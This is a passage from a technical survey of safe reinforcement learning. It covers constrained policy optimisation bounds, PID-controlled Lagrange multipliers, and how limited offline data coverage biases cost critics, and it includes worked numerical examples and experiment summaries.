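Combining the error limit with the trust region gives a guarantee for each update that solves the trust-region problem exactly:

J_C(π′) ≤ κ + √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the last term is about 140, while researchers often set budgets near 25. If each step costs at most 1, every policy's discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the guarantee rules out no policy. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the term rises to about 560, while their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

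The formula still shows that the possible excess shrinks to zero as δ does, so taking smaller steps is a sound response to violations. The excess also does not accumulate across updates, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost. The limit on the excess therefore has the same form after every update.

But the guarantee assumes exact values for the current cost and the advantages. Tangri and Calliess, who extend it to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, note that neither version accounts for estimation error. The guarantee also does not cover recovery steps, which start from a policy too far over budget to meet the constraint. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a different way to restrict unsafe actions, argues more broadly that methods such as CPO never formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training.

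The bound is loose partly because of how it is proved. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) point out that it becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, although the true difference in average reward per step between two policies stays finite. They replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that measures how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. For example, if a furnace returns to much the same condition within an hour whatever the operator does, one unusual action has little effect after that hour. Their bound stays finite at γ = 1, but the coefficient depends on how the system responds to the new policy, which is unknown during learning.

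Limiting the undiscounted number of collisions in an episode means setting γ = 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the original TRPO guarantee then permits no change to the policy, though it adds that some other useful limit on the step may exist. Practitioners still use undiscounted costs without such a limit. Tangri and Calliess, for example, did so in their experiments, although their bound is infinite in that case.

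### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, described earlier, a robot runs around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe zone. For the four-legged ant robot, the circle had a radius of 10 and the zone extended 3 units to either side of the centre. There were no walls, so only the cost signal marked the edge of the zone. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

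| Robot and task | Budget | New steps per update | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 100,000 | 10 |

The point robot is a simple mass with two controls, while the humanoid has 10 controls and a state of 102 numbers. Ordinary TRPO exceeded the budget on these tasks, which confirmed that the most rewarding behaviour was unsafe. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, almost exactly for the point robot. These curves mostly show the shaped cost, because the algorithm constrained that cost. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO came close to the budget without shaping, and shaping corrected nearly all of the remaining error.

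Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, which adjusts λ gradually from one update to the next, whereas CPO computes it from scratch each time. Both methods used the same trust-region steps and line search. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended within budget but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle it stayed roughly on budget until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

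The comparison with fixed penalties tested only three weights on the ant, which ignored the constraint at a weight of 1 and learned nothing at 5. The third weight was 50. A value between 1 and 5 may well have worked, so the result shows that fixed penalties are sensitive to the choice of weight, not that they all fail. CPO removes the need to search for a weight, but it has sensitive settings of its own. With the ant and the humanoid, one way of estimating cost advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, and the researchers had to tune another parameter to prevent this.

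### Later tests and repairs

These results did not carry over well to harder tasks. In 2019 Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, ran CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym with a budget of 25 and no cost shaping. It missed the budget on almost all of them. On average, it exceeded the budget by 59% as much as PPO, a standard method that ignores cost. TRPO with a learned Lagrange multiplier exceeded it by only 2% as much as PPO, but earned a third of PPO's return, while CPO earned 78%. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the 2017 finding, and they blame approximation errors in CPO. They used three seeds per environment and tuned each method by hand, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

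*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives two reasons for the overshoot. CPO relies on noisy estimates of cost advantages, and the budget has no effect on an update until the policy's cost is close to it, so updates can take the policy directly to the limit and past it. The paper's method, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that rises steeply as a candidate policy's cost approaches the budget. The trust region would then contain only feasible policies if costs were known exactly. Because costs are estimated, a policy can still exceed the budget, in which case C-TRPO updates it only to reduce cost until the cost is down to 80% of the budget. On eight simulated tasks, C-TRPO finished within budget with competitive returns, and CPO did not.

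CPO did better in more recent tests. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) retested it with a budget of 25 on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In tasks that limited the robot's speed, CPO's cost was 19.6 for an ant and 18.3 for a humanoid. On four navigation tasks, its cost was between 25.0 and 33.3. An overshoot of up to a third still violates the budget, though it is far smaller than the worst-case formula allows.

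Other researchers have kept the trust-region update and changed what it constrains. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost for approaching them, to offset the cost critic's underestimates. Tangri and Calliess use their mean-and-variance condition in the same update, which lowers reward. With a permitted violation probability of 2%, their method exceeded the budget on 0.2% of runs in a battery-powered ant task, compared with 3.0% for a version of CPO that counted violations directly. Their method earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO. In a navigation task, it had a violation rate of 1.1% and a reward of 4.0, compared with 6.0% and 12.1 for CPO. Much of the lost reward is due to the inequality behind the method, which has to hold for every cost distribution with the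 same mean and variance.

### New samples at every update

CPO makes all its estimates from runs of the current policy, which supply that policy's cost, its advantages and the states over which the program averages. Achiam and colleagues designed it this way to avoid *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the value or cost of one policy from the records of another. They considered this a hard problem in its own right, and a direct search for the best feasible policy nearby would require solving it for every candidate.

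Constrained policy optimisation needs a great deal of data. In Ant-Circle, 350 updates took 35 million simulated steps, or 100,000 per update, while the power-station logs described earlier held one to two million records per plant. A plant that logs a record every 20 to 30 seconds would take 23 to 35 days to produce enough data for a single update.

With a fixed dataset, a program could treat the behaviour policy π_β as its current policy and take one such step, if it could estimate the probabilities with which π_β chose its actions. A second step would need a sample of the states that the new policy visits, which the dataset does not contain. The program could reuse the old records, but its surrogates are accurate only near π_β, so the trust region would have to stay centred there. Repeated updates could then move the policy no further than a single update could. A wider region would allow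 more improvement but increase the error in the predicted cost.

An offline program also cannot use new runs to correct its mistakes. When CPO overshoots its budget, the next batch of runs reveals the excess, and the program can lower the cost again. Ray and colleagues observe that methods without a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Reusing old data reduces the number of new runs, but Li and Kooij (2026) report in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that methods which do so tend to exceed their budgets, partly because their estimates of cumulative cost are biased. Li and Kooij's remedy combines more cautious cost estimates with a limit on the cost of exploration, but it still collects new data throughout training.

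## Lagrangian penalties and their PID control

TRPO with a learned multiplier kept closer to its budget than CPO did in the 2019 Safety Gym tests. But adjusting the multiplier λ gradually tends to make the cost swing above and below the budget during training. Stooke and colleagues traced these swings to the rule that adjusts λ and replaced it with PID control, which engineers have long used to regulate machinery.

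### The standard update

In each round, the program runs its current policy, measures the cost J_C, and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − κ)).

It then takes a few steps to improve the policy on J − λJ_C, and starts the next round. The learning rate K_I sets how fast λ moves. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 35 and K_I = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1. When the cost is under budget, λ falls, but never below zero. Stooke and colleagues trained separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly, which would quickly make a single critic for r − λc outdated.

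The method is sensitive to its settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide from the widely used OmniSafe software library, warns that a high learning rate or starting value for λ can lead to low reward, and that low values can lead to violations. The convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which favours a low learning rate. But at a low rate, as Stooke and colleagues point out, many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

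If λ starts at zero and never hits its lower limit, it equals K_I times the sum of all past excesses over the budget. Control engineers call this *integral control*, because the output depends on the accumulated error. The sum keeps growing while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is falling fast, so λ peaks only when the cost gets back to the budget. By then the penalty is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the budget before λ has time to fall.

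### Cost and multiplier as an oscillator

Stooke and colleagues made this precise with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) = −J the objective to minimise, and g(x) = J_C − κ the excess cost, which should settle at zero. If we treat the updates as continuous and write a dot for a rate of change, the method becomes

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g  and  λ̇ = K_I g.

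Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g ∇g = 0,  with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget, and Aẋ acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. But A depends on the curvature of the return and the cost, and the designer does not control that curvature.

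A small example shows what happens without friction. Suppose the policy has one parameter, which equals its expected cost, and each extra unit of cost earns one extra unit of return. Both functions are straight lines, so A = 0, and the equations reduce to ẋ = 1 − λ and λ̇ = K_I (x − κ). If the cost reaches the budget while λ is still zero, then t updates later

x − κ = sin(√K_I · t) / √K_I  and  λ = 1 − cos(√K_I · t).

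With K_I = 0.01, the cost peaks at 10 units over budget after about 16 updates. The multiplier λ peaks at 2 after about 31 updates, when the cost is back at the budget and falling fastest. The full cycle takes 63 updates, so λ trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in training curves for DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot must press buttons while avoiding hazards. They describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

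In the example, raising K_I to 1 reduces the overshoot to 1 unit and shortens the cycle to about 6 updates, but the oscillation never dies out.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

A *PID controller* combines three responses to an error. The proportional term depends on the error's present size, the integral term on its accumulated past, and the derivative term on how fast it is changing. The *gains* K_P, K_I and K_D set the strengths of these three terms.

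With the proportional term, λ includes K_P times the current excess, and the equation of motion becomes

ẍ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ) ẋ + K_I g ∇g = 0.

The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so the new term can only add damping in the direction that changes the cost. In the example, K_P = 0.2 is just enough to stop the oscillation at K_I = 0.01. The cost peaks at 3.7 units over budget instead of 10, then returns to the budget without dropping below it.

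The proportional term alone cannot keep the cost at the budget. In the example, holding the cost steady requires λ = 1, and with K_P = 0.2 and no integral term, λ reaches 1 only if the cost stays 5 units over budget. The integral term removes this permanent excess because it keeps growing until the excess is gone.

The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under budget. With integral and derivative terms only, the equation is

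(I + K_D ∇g∇gᵀ) ẍ + Aẋ + (K_I g + K_D ẋᵀ∇²g ẋ) ∇g = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The first bracket works like extra mass, which makes the cost slower to change. The second contains a new force that depends on how the cost curves along the policy's path, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. In the straight-line example this force is zero, and K_D = 3 halves the overshoot from 10 to 5. It also doubles the length of the cycle and adds no friction, so stopping the oscillation still takes a proportional term.

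### The algorithm and a worked update

The program starts with an accumulated excess S of 0 and a previous cost of 0. In each round, it performs these steps:

1. Measure the cost J_C of the current policy.
2. Compute the excess, Δ = J_C − κ.
3. Compute the rise in cost since the last round, D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
4. Update the accumulated excess, S ← max(0, S + Δ).
5. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I S + K_D D).
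6. Store J_C as the previous cost, and update the policy with the new λ.

The lower limit in step 4 prevents a long safe period from building up a negative sum that would delay the response to a later violation. Step 3 ignores falls in cost, so the derivative term resists only increases.

Suppose the budget is 25, S is 0, and the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The cost was 30 in the last round and is now 35. The excess is 10, S becomes 10, and the rise is 5, so

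λ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.6.

The integral term alone would give 0.1. The next two rows of the table continue the example with costs of 28 and 20.

| Measured cost | Δ | S | D | λ with PID | λ with integral term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 20 | −5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

When the cost falls to 28, the PID multiplier drops by almost three quarters, while the integral-only multiplier is still rising. A controller this quick would also respond to noise in real measurements, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and measured the rise in cost over 15 rounds instead of one.

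### Keeping updates on the same scale

A large λ also makes the gradient of J − λJ_C large, and an oversized step can undo what the policy has learned. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which leaves its best policy unchanged. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy gradient becomes

(1 − u) ∇J − u ∇J_C.

The two weights always add up to one. At λ = 1.6, they are about 0.62 for the cost gradient and 0.38 for the reward gradient. The researchers applied the same rescaling to the standard method, so the rescaling does not explain any difference between the two methods in their tests.

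Another problem is that the optimal multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. If the delivery robot's rewards were ten times larger, its best policy would be the same, but the optimal multiplier would rise from 4/30 to 40/30. To reproduce the original training run, a designer would have to multiply the starting λ and all three gains by ten. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during a single run as the policy improves.

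The remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖, the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's. The two terms then have equal influence on the update at λ = 1, whatever the units of reward and cost. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten makes both terms ten times longer and leaves the direction of the update unchanged.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, with a budget of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without the correction, the three training runs differed greatly. The run with tenfold rewards behaved as if all its gains were ten times smaller, and its multiplier had not settled by the end of training. With the correction, the three runs were nearly identical. An alternative ratio, based on how far each objective would change the policy's action probabilities, also worked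 but gave less uniform results.

### What the Safety Gym experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and chose the gains by hand. On DoggoButton1, they tried budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 with K_I = 0.01. The cost oscillated under integral control, and a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at every budget.

They studied K_I most closely on DoggoGoal2, in which the same robot walks to goals through a denser field of hazards, with a budget of 50. Under integral control, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, as the equations predict, but the highest values also reduced the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, a wide range of K_I was workable, since most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high as long as it was below 0.1.

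To compare whole training runs, the researchers used a *cost figure of merit*, which adds up the excess over the budget across all policies in the run:

Σₖ max(0, D(π_k) − κ),

where D(π_k) is the undiscounted cost of an episode under the k-th policy. With a budget of 25, costs of 30, 20 and 35 give 5 + 0 + 10 = 15. A safe policy adds nothing and cannot offset an unsafe one, so a run that oscillates around the budget scores badly even if its average cost is acceptable. Proportional control improved this figure in all four tasks that the researchers tested, for every K_I below about 0.1. On DoggoGoal2 it also reached combinations of high return and low total excess that integral control did not reach at any rate. Each result was an average of only four runs.

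Return fell at high K_I because the multiplier λ kept jumping between extremes. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, the policy learned almost nothing but how to lower its cost in some rounds and ignored the cost in others. With proportional control and K_I = 0.001, λ held fairly steady, so the policy could learn about reward in every round.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In a separate test on PointGoal1, the researchers raised the budget from 10 to 35 partway through training. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually to its new limit, which would give a human supervisor time to step in.

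### Later work on tuning the multiplier

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) connects proportional-integral control with the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from the 1960s and adds a penalty of (c/2)g² to the Lagrangian. The gradient of this penalty is c·g∇g, so the policy update uses a multiplier of λ + c·g, an integral term plus a proportional one. For constraints that require g to be exactly zero, the two methods produce the same sequence of solutions. For upper limits such as a safety budget, they settle at the same points. The analysis confirms that a large enough proportional gain removes oscillations near a solution, but too large a gain makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence.

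The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single step for each adjustment of λ. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over the data per adjustment, so the guarantees do not cover their experiments. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the older method directly in such cases.

Experimental results are more mixed on how easy the controller is to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports that too high a proportional gain itself causes oscillations, and that too high a derivative gain makes λ overreact to noise. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed multiplier, the standard update and a proportional-integral controller in a study of 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the budget even within a task. On two navigation tasks, the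 standard update did better than the best fixed multiplier, which shows that λ's path during training matters as well as its final value.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the problem of stability to the choice of gains. Their evidence is thin because they tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. When the two gains are equal, the proportional term counts the latest excess one extra time, which adds very little damping. On DoggoButton1 and PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains a hundred times K_I. Spoor and colleagues do show that a common default setting may bring little benefit.

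Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often policies exceeded the budget during training, using four learning algorithms on two tasks. PID control lowered this rate in seven of the eight comparisons. With PPO on a task where a car pushes a box, for example, the rate fell from 68% to 62%. But even with PID, between 45% and 73% of the measurements were over budget. The paper's own controller, which includes PID as a special case, also estimates how the cost is drifting as the policy changes and gradually tightens the budget from the initial cost to the true limit. It lowered the rate to 42% with PPO on the box-pushing task, but the rate was still around 70% with two of the algorithms on the other task.

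*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) identifies a problem that arises when the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. If the cost is 100 units over budget for the first 50 rounds, the sum S reaches 5,000, and bringing it back to zero would take 500 rounds at 10 units under budget. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight. This prevents the build-up, but the average stops growing when the excess is constant, so it can leave a permanent excess, which the integral term was meant to remove.

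Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy. This multiplier is zero when the cost is under budget and jumps to the highest permitted value when the cost is over. A very high K_I approximates this switch, which is consistent with the violent swings on DoggoButton1. Yu and colleagues make the response gradual by adding a quadratic term in λ. They also give extra weight to the costs of high-reward runs, so that the penalty can begin before the average cost exceeds the budget.

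Most of these tests involve one budget. With several budgets, each cost has its own multiplier, and the penalties can interfere with each other, as Lim and Yoo (2026) explain in *LOCU*. If lowering one cost raises another, their gradients may partly cancel, leaving the policy almost unchanged. If the gradients point the same way, their combined effect may be too strong and start new oscillations.

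### A fresh measurement in every round

Like CPO, all these controllers need new runs to reveal and correct their mistakes. In the Safety Gym experiments, the program estimated the current policy's cost in each round from about 13,000 new steps, which usually included the ends of several episodes. Training for 40 million steps therefore produced about 3,000 estimates.

The costs recorded in a fixed dataset stay the same whatever λ does, so they can't measure the new policy's cost. Suppose the behaviour policy π_β had an average cost of 30 and the budget is 25. If the program used 30 as its measurement, S would grow by 5 in every round, and λ would keep rising long after the new policy had become safe. If π_β had cost 20, λ would stay at zero however dangerous the new policy became. An offline program can instead use a critic's estimate of the new policy's cost, but the controller then holds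 that estimate at the budget, not the true cost. If the estimate is 10 units too low, the true cost settles at 35 while the controller's measured error is zero.

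## How limited data coverage distorts cost estimates and the choice of policy

A cost critic can be badly wrong even if every recorded cost is correct, because it must also estimate the cost of actions that do not appear in the data.

### How one missing action spoils other estimates

To train a cost critic for a new policy π, the program takes a record (s, a, c, s′) and moves the estimate Q_C(s, a) towards the target

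c + γ Q_C(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π.

Using the critic's own estimate in its target is called *bootstrapping*. Every input to the target comes from the dataset except a′, which π chooses. If the dataset has no record of that action in s′, the network's estimate of Q_C(s′, a′) depends on how it fit other actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error *extrapolation error*.

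Suppose that at one junction, every recorded trip by the delivery robot kept to the road, but the new policy cuts across a yard. Crossing the yard has an expected cost of 50, but the critic, trained only on roads, estimates it at 5. If the streets have zero cost and γ = 0.9, the critic gives the street before the junction a cost of 4.5 instead of 45, and the street before that 4.05 instead of 40.5. These estimates can be wrong even if the log contains thousands of trips along both streets. Checking the critic against the data does not reveal the error, because the critic satisfies the recursion exactly at every record.

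We can work out how such errors add up. Let δ(s, a) be the one-step error, meaning the critic's estimate minus the correct average of its target. Subtracting the recursion for the true cost shows that the total error e satisfies

e(s, a) = δ(s, a) + γ E[ e(s′, a′) ].

The error in the estimated expected cost of policy π is therefore the average one-step error δ over the occupancy measure of π, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an average δ of −0.1 makes the estimate 10 units too low. Training reduces δ on the state-action pairs in the dataset, but this average depends on the pairs that π visits.

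Fujimoto and colleagues identify two more sources of error. If the log contains only a few records of an action, the next states in those records may be unrepresentative. Even with enough records, the network may fit rare state-action pairs poorly because training gives most weight to common ones.

One study tested an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on a simulated hopping robot, with a reward but no cost signal. One dataset came from a million steps of highly varied behaviour, and another from a million steps by an expert. In a third test, two agents learned from the same records at the same time with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the records. The other agent did much worse in every trial. The agent trained on the expert data soon drifted to actions that the expert did not take, and its value estimates grew without limit.

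More data of the same kind may not help, because it still does not show what happens when the policy takes other actions. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on expert data. The robot's true returns were negative while the critic's estimates were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not fix this.

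*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains the theoretical limits for critics that are weighted sums of d features. In some tasks of H steps, every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to find a good policy, even if the records vary in every feature and the critic can represent the true values. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion records. More data reduces the error from random noise in the targets, but not the error from targets the critic cannot represent exactly, which can multiply from step to step. These results concern rewards, but a cost critic uses the same recursion.

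### Why optimisation favours underestimated costs

Even if the critic's errors are as often high as low, they do not cancel out, because the policy favors actions with low cost estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 20, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 10 or 30 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But a policy that picks the action with the lower estimate will pick one estimated at 10 three times out of four, so the average estimate for its chosen action is 15. With ten such actions, that average is almost exactly 10.

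*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the constraint violations of methods that reuse old data to underestimated costs. When the multiplier λ is above zero, the policy update lowers the estimated cost, so it tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Bootstrapping then carries the low estimates to earlier states. The researchers checked this on two simulated tasks by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its actual cost with the critic's estimate. A standard off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier severely underestimated its cost and exceeded the budget, even though it was still collecting new data.

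Actions with the fewest records have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look best by luck. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show this with a single choice between several actions. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains only one try of an inferior action and that try gave 1, the action has the highest recorded average. They prove that, for any log of at least 500 records, there are problems in which choosing the action with the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward, even though about 91% of the records show the best action.

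Rare accidents make this worse for costs. Suppose an action causes damage of 100 one time in ten, so its expected cost is 10. If the log contains only one try, there is a 90% chance that the recorded cost is zero. Among several such actions with one record each, some will almost certainly have a recorded cost of zero, and a policy that minimises recorded cost will choose from those.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an offline method that uses a cost critic to rule out unsafe actions. Stopping the critic's training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps raised violations only slightly. All these critics learned from the same records, so the experiment measures the effect of less training and provides little evidence about actions missing from the data.

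### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of coverage compares the policy's occupancy measure, ρ^π, with the share of the records that each state-action pair makes up, ρ_D:

C^π = max over all (s, a) of ρ^π(s, a) / ρ_D(s, a).

This is the *concentrability coefficient* of π. It equals 1 if the data have the same distribution as π's behaviour, and it is infinite if π visits a state-action pair that has zero probability under the data distribution.

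Suppose 1% of the robot's records show the fast route and 99% show the slow one. The best policy takes each route half the time, so the ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the fast route and about 0.5 for the slow route. The coefficient is the larger ratio, 50. A log of 1,000 trips would contain about 10 fast ones, compared with 500 if the best policy had collected the data. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so the error in the fast route's average cost is about seven times as large.

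*Single-policy concentrability* requires this coefficient to be finite for one particular policy, usually the best feasible one. *Full coverage* requires a single finite limit on the coefficient across all policies. In the robot's case that limit is 100, because "always fast" has a ratio of 1/0.01.

For a single choice between actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss of reward below roughly √(C/N), where N is the number of records and C, the coefficient of the best action, is at least 2. If C rises from 2 to 50, the same guarantee therefore requires 25 times as much data.

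Full coverage is rarely realistic. Che gives the example of the board game Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy. A designer could spread the data evenly over all the combinations, but the coefficient would then grow with their number. In safety problems, full coverage also requires records of what dangerous policies do. A hospital's log, for example, would have to include lethal doses.

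Data that does not cover the best policy at all may be useless. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with three actions and a log that contains only the first, which has reward 0. In one possible world, the second action has reward 1 and the third has reward 0. In another, these rewards are swapped. Both worlds produce the same log, so any algorithm will choose the rewarding action at most half the time in at least one of them. The same argument applies if an unrecorded action has cost 0 in one world and 100 in the other. Steier notes that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement without further assumptions.

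Data that cover only the best policy may still be too little. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) explains that, under weak assumptions about the value functions, checking that the policy the program returns is good may require data on that policy, and nobody knows beforehand which policy it will be. The usual solution is to assume full coverage again.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that a safety budget adds another difficulty, because a method that adjusts λ has to estimate the cost of each policy it passes through during training. If λ is slightly too low, the robot's best response is to take the fast route every time, a policy with a coefficient of 100 instead of 50. In a larger problem, an intermediate policy may go where there are no records, yet its estimated cost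 determines the next λ. Ko and colleagues prove a guarantee for an algorithm that avoids this kind of evaluation.

A small coefficient also does not ensure that the data are good. Che describes a result by Foster and colleagues in which every policy has a coefficient of at most 16, yet the number of records needed still grows with the number of states. This happens because the data include situations that no policy can reach, such as a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf. The program has no way to identify these records as irrelevant, so they distort its estimates. Logs of complete runs from real policies do not contain such records.

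### Why costs must be accurate in absolute terms

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that bias does more harm in the cost estimate than in the reward estimate. If a critic overestimates the return of every policy by 5, the best policy stays the same because the differences between returns don't change. Multiplying all returns by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either.

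Expected cost, however, has to stay below a fixed number. If the critic's estimate is J_C(π) + b, the program enforces

J_C(π) + b ≤ κ, which is the same as J_C(π) ≤ κ − b.

A uniform bias in the cost estimates therefore changes the effective budget, even though the stated budget stays the same. If the critic underestimates the cost of both of the robot's routes by 5 units, a stated budget of 25 allows a true cost of 30, and the robot takes the fast route two thirds of the time instead of half.

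Offline, the bias will often differ between the routes, because they have different numbers of records. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the slow route's cost at 10, but its estimate for the fast route differs from the true cost of 40. If that estimate is 30, the program selects the largest p that satisfies 10 + 20p ≤ 25 and takes the fast route 75% of the time. If the estimate is 55, the condition becomes 10 + 45p ≤ 25, and the program takes the fast route only a third of the time.

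| Estimated cost of the fast route | Share of trips on it | True expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or less | 100% | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 75% | 32.5 | 9 |
| 40 (correct) | 50% | 25 | 8 |
| 55 | 33% | 20 | 7.33 |

When the estimate is 30, one policy has an estimated cost of exactly 25 and a return of 9, which is higher than any feasible policy can achieve. Overestimating cost reduces reward but keeps the robot within budget.

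Even a small error in the cost estimate can move the multiplier λ in the wrong direction. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the critic estimates 24, λ falls when it should rise. Wu and colleagues make the same point, and add that an inaccurate reward estimate can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly.

With a budget, though, a critic that ranks the rewards correctly can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the robot has a third, medium route with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 25. It should never take this route, because mixing the fast and slow routes earns 8 at the same cost. If the critic overestimates the medium reward by 1, it still ranks the three routes correctly, at 6, 8.5 and 10. But the medium route now looks better than the mixture, so the robot takes it every time and earns 7.5 instead of 8.

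Liu and colleagues' argument thus holds when the reward bias is the same for every policy, but extrapolation seldom produces such a bias. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, the critic overvalued unfamiliar actions relative to familiar ones, which was enough to ruin the policy. The remaining asymmetry is that reward estimates must be accurate about the differences between policies, while cost estimates must also be accurate in absolute terms.

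Liu and colleagues offer some experimental support. They tested CPQ, an offline safe method that relies on a cost critic, on five simulated tasks with a budget of 10. Its normalised cost (measured cost divided by the budget) was between 0 and 0.14 on three tasks but 4.28 and 9.67 on the two drone tasks. The researchers attribute such results to biased estimates that push the multiplier too high or too low. The results are consistent with that explanation, but other causes are possible because the researchers did not report how far the critics' estimates were from the true costs.

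### Rewarding records that break the budget

The mix of safe and unsafe behaviour in the data also affects how hard the problem is. To describe it, Liu and colleagues plot each recorded run as a point, with its total cost on one axis and its total reward on the other. They then define two curves:

- the *Pareto frontier*, PF(κ), is the highest reward of any recorded run with a cost of at most κ,
- the *inverse Pareto frontier*, IPF(κ), is the highest reward of any recorded run with a cost of at least κ.

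A dataset is *ε-reducible* for a budget κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε. Suppose four runs have costs of 10, 20, 35 and 40 and rewards of 6, 7, 5 and 10. With a budget of 25, the frontier PF is 7, the highest reward among runs within the budget, and the inverse frontier IPF is 10, the highest among runs over it. So ε is −3, and a program that copies the most rewarding behaviour will exceed the budget. Without the last run, the inverse frontier drops to 5 and ε rises to 2. The most rewarding behaviour is now safe, so the problem reduces to ordinary unconstrained offline learning. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within a given task, a smaller ε makes the best solution harder to find.

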